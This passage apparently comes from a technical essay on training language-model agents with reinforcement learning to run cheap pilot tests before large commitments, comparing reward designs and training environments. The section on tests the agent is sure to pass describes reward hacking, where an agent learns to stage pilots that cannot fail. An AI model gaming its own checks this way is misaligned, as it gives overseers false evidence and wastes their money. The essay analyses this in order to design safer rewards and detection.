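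The same problem could affect pilots, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does. If an agent runs a pilot in 1% of its attempts, 92% of groups of eight attempts will contain no pilot and so provide no training signal about piloting. If imitation first raises the rate to 10%, the share of groups without a pilot falls to 43%. Fine-tuning on instructed counterexamples, as Jhaveri and colleagues did, is one way to raise the rate.

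### AutoLLMResearch: learning from cheap experiments

In *AutoLLMResearch*, Guo, Chawla and colleagues (2026) trained agents to use the results of experiments that need little compute when choosing ones that need much more. The larger experiments are training runs for language models, and the agent chooses settings such as the learning rate or the mixture of training data. Running them during reinforcement learning would be far too slow, so the researchers collected results that had taken more than a million hours of processor time and put them in a lookup table. When the agent proposes a configuration, it gets the recorded result within seconds.

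In training, the agent reads the best configurations from small experiments and proposes some for medium-sized ones. In the final test, it reads the medium-sized results and has one to five trials to find good settings for large ones. Training has two stages, as in Crafter. The model first imitates successful attempts. Where every attempt failed, the researchers show a model the best configuration and have it write the rest of an attempt that reaches that configuration. The second stage is reinforcement learning, with a reward based on regret across all trials.

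Before training, the best configuration Qwen3-4B found fell short of the best available by an average of 0.247 on a scale from 0 to 1. Imitation alone reduced this gap to 0.144, reinforcement learning alone to 0.190, and the two together to 0.035. In one case, the untrained model reasoned that more training data calls for a higher learning rate and chose the highest one available. The trained model also considered that larger models need lower rates, and chose a moderate one.

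The researchers also tried misleading preliminary experiments, in which the settings that did best in training did worst in the final test. In this setup, an earlier method, NAP, had a gap of about 0.43. The new agent also got worse, but by less, and it recovered once the training set included some experiments that were not misleading.

These agents learn to interpret pilot results but not to decide whether to run a pilot, because the results are already in the prompt. The reward also discourages exploration among the full training runs. Suppose the best configuration scores 90 and the worst 50. An agent whose three trials score 80, 80 and 80 gets a reward of −0.25. An agent whose trials score 50, 70 and 90 gets −0.5, even though it has found the best configuration. That makes sense for full training runs, where a bad trial wastes a lot of computing power. For an agent that runs small pilots,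 the reward should instead penalize each trial according to the computing power it uses.

### Comparing rewards for testing

A developer who finds profit too noisy may want to reward testing directly. The simplest way is to add a fixed bonus for each test, but this is a mistake. It is also a mistake to add a fixed penalty on top of the test's real cost, perhaps to keep agents from sending too many e-mails. The table shows how much more reward the dentist agent gets from running the pilot than from its best choice without one. The pilot costs $500 and is right 90% of the time.

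| Prior | Profit after test costs | With a $600 bonus per pilot | With a $2,500 penalty per pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | $1,400 | $2,000 | −$1,100 |
| 0.40 | $4,300 | $4,900 | $1,800 |
| 0.60 | $2,200 | $2,800 | −$300 |
| 0.95 | −$500 | $100 | −$3,000 |

With the bonus, the agent runs the pilot even at a prior of 0.95, where no result would change its plan. If it can repeat the pilot, each repetition adds another $100 of reward. After 100 useless pilots, it has gained $10,000 in reward and spent $50,000. A $400 bonus would prevent this loop but still cause some waste. At a prior of 0.82, the pilot is worth $390, so the agent should not pay $500 for it, but with the $400 bonus it would.

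The penalty makes the agent skip pilots that would have earned it $1,400 and $2,200. A penalty is justified only for harms not reflected in profit, such as the time taken from dentists who receive the e-mails, and it should be about as large as those harms.

Bonuses also weaken the link between reward and success in real training. In an experiment described in *InfoAgent* (2025), a search agent earned extra reward for finding intermediate facts on the way to an answer. With a large bonus, the reward stayed about 0.2 higher than without it, because some failed attempts earned the bonus. Those attempts may have made real progress, but a developer who watched only the reward would have overestimated how often the agent succeeded.

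A more selective approach is to reward steps for the information they provide. *ICA* (2026) describes a method called IGPO that rewards each step by how much it raises the probability of the correct answer. *CIGPO* (2026) calculates a similar reward with a frozen copy of a model, so training can't change how the reward is measured. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) rewards each question to a user by how much information it draws out, up to a cap. A question that makes no progress gets no information reward and a small penalty for the wasted turn.

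In the dentist pilot, with a prior of 0.4, a reward like IGPO's would credit the agent for an average rise of about 30 percentage points in the probability it gives to the truth. Repeating the test earns less and less, because the total rise can never exceed 100 points. That removes the endless loop, but the agent can still earn reward for facts that do not affect its decision. If it can recover $9,000 of a failed campaign's cost, it should launch regardless of the pilot's result, yet it still earns the full 30 points for running the pilot. It would waste $500 on the pilot if the value of complete certainty in training were set above about $1,650.

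Profit after test costs is therefore the safest main reward. If it is too noisy, the developer can reduce the noise without rewarding the agent for testing. In a simulation, the reward can be a decision's average profit over many runs of the same market, instead of its profit from one lucky or unlucky run. Chen and colleagues tried this in their bandit problems by rewarding the true average of the chosen option. In their noisier problems, this slightly improved the 7-billion-parameter model, but a 3-billion-parameter model still failed to learn without a rule to copy. The developer could also move credit between steps, as Zou and colleagues do, since this doesn't change the final reward.

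### What the training markets need

An agent can learn to test selectively only if its training includes markets where different choices are right. If plausible strategies always succeed, the agent learns to skip every pilot, and if they always fail, it learns to drop every campaign. The success rate also has to vary. If dentists buy in exactly 40% of markets, the agent can learn to pilot every time without reading any evidence about its chances. The instructions should give accurate base rates that range from very low to very high.

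The markets should also differ in the cost and accuracy of a test and in how much money the agent can recover after a failure. Ding and colleagues varied the costs and plain training still produced a fixed habit, so variety is necessary but does not guarantee that the agent will adapt. A few small tests should mislead for reasons the agent can discover, as some of Guo and colleagues' cheap experiments did.

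Delayed results need particular attention because LaMer, Calibrate-Then-Act, CaRT and AutoLLMResearch all return the result of an action at once. An agent trained only on immediate results could learn to treat the first figure it sees as final, the mistake GPT-5.5 made with its defective phones. In a better training market, orders would arrive over two weeks, returns would come later, and the agent would have other work while it waited. Some markets should have deadlines that make waiting too expensive.

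Training would be less useful if obvious clues let the agent skip the test. For example, if products that sell well also have longer descriptions, the agent can learn to choose by length instead of running a pilot. Simulated people can also provide shortcuts. Zou and colleagues trained a telephone customer service agent that could either use its own tools or guide a simulated customer through a repair. Ordinary training taught it to rely on the customer, which solved some problems but left it poor at those that needed its own tools. A simulated dentist played by a language model might similarly say "yes" when the agent asks whether it would buy, even if it wouldn't, as real dentists also do. Simulated purchases should follow fixed rules that the agent can't influence by asking.

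### Tests that the agent is sure to pass

If passing a pilot releases money or earns a bonus, an agent can benefit from designing one that cannot fail. It might contact only dentists who have already asked for the software, count opened e-mails, or set the pass mark at one sale. The agent doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone, because training makes such designs more common if they earn more reward.

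Even when profit is the only reward, a harness that allows the full campaign only after a pilot passes can give the agent a reason to stage a pilot that always passes. In markets where dentists buy 95% of the time, an agent earns $12,275 on average with an honest pilot and $13,250 with a staged one, because the honest pilot sometimes blocks a good campaign. Staging is more profitable whenever dentists buy in more than about 86% of training markets. To remove the incentive, the developer could include more markets where dentists don't buy, or let the agent skip the pilot when it has strong evidence.

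A staged pilot followed by a successful campaign looks like good practice, so the developer can't detect the problem from results. But the developer can check in the simulator whether the core assumption is true, and can therefore run the agent's pilot in paired markets, as in the evaluation proposed earlier. If the pilot passes 98% of the time in the good market and 95% in the bad one, its result provides almost no evidence about the assumption.

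Developers could use the same comparison in training by basing any reward for test design on how much the measured pass rates would improve the agent's decision at the stated base rate. At a prior of 0.4, the honest dentist pilot would be worth $4,800 before its cost, and the staged one would be worth nothing. Passing the test would not affect this reward, so the agent would gain nothing by making the test easier. The agent must not be able to read the simulator's hidden values. Nobody has yet tested this reward on language models.

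### From small models and short tasks to long ones

| Work | Largest model trained | Task | What the model learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues (LaMer) | 8 billion parameters | Up to three attempts at a game or errand | Success, discounted for later attempts |
| Ding and colleagues (Calibrate-Then-Act) | 8 billion | About three or four turns | Correct answers, discounted for tests and code runs |
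| Liu and colleagues (CaRT) | 3 billion | Up to 20 questions, or one mathematics problem | Paired examples of stopping and continuing |
| Paglieri and colleagues | 8 billion | A long survival game | Imitation, then progress minus the cost of plans |
| Guo and colleagues (AutoLLMResearch) | 4 billion | Up to five trials | Imitation, then regret over all trials |
| Zou and colleagues | 14 billion | A conversation, sometimes with tools | Final success, with credit moved between steps |

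These experiments show that training can change when a model explores, stops or plans. None of them trained a model to run a pilot before spending most of a budget it could not recover. Except for Crafter, the tasks are also far shorter than a simulated year of business, and the agent rarely has to remember a test result for long.

The results could underestimate current frontier models. Self-locking depends on a model making poor use of evidence, and Zou and colleagues found that informative questions were more closely linked to reward when a stronger model interpreted the answers. A frontier model might therefore get a clearer signal from the same training. *Connect the Dots* (June 2026) still described frontier models as falling short when they must adapt to a new environment and balance exploration with exploitation. Their ARC-AGI-3 scores by November show that this description is too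 broad, at least for games. The published experiments also don't show how much similar training frontier models have already had.

Long tasks could just as easily make training harder. Training would have to use a single profit figure to assign credit across thousands of actions, most of which have nothing to do with the pilot. Even in the simple dentist market, it took about 47 runs of each kind to distinguish the pilot's benefit from chance. If each run needed 1,000 calls to the model, that comparison would take about 94,000 calls.

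A developer could reduce this by training the agent on the decision instead of the whole year. In Business Arena, for example, the agent could start from many saved points just before a large order and practice choosing between the order and a small test. The simulator would then play out the rest of the year under a fixed policy. Full-length runs would be needed mainly to check that the agent still tests when it has to notice an upcoming large commitment on its own.
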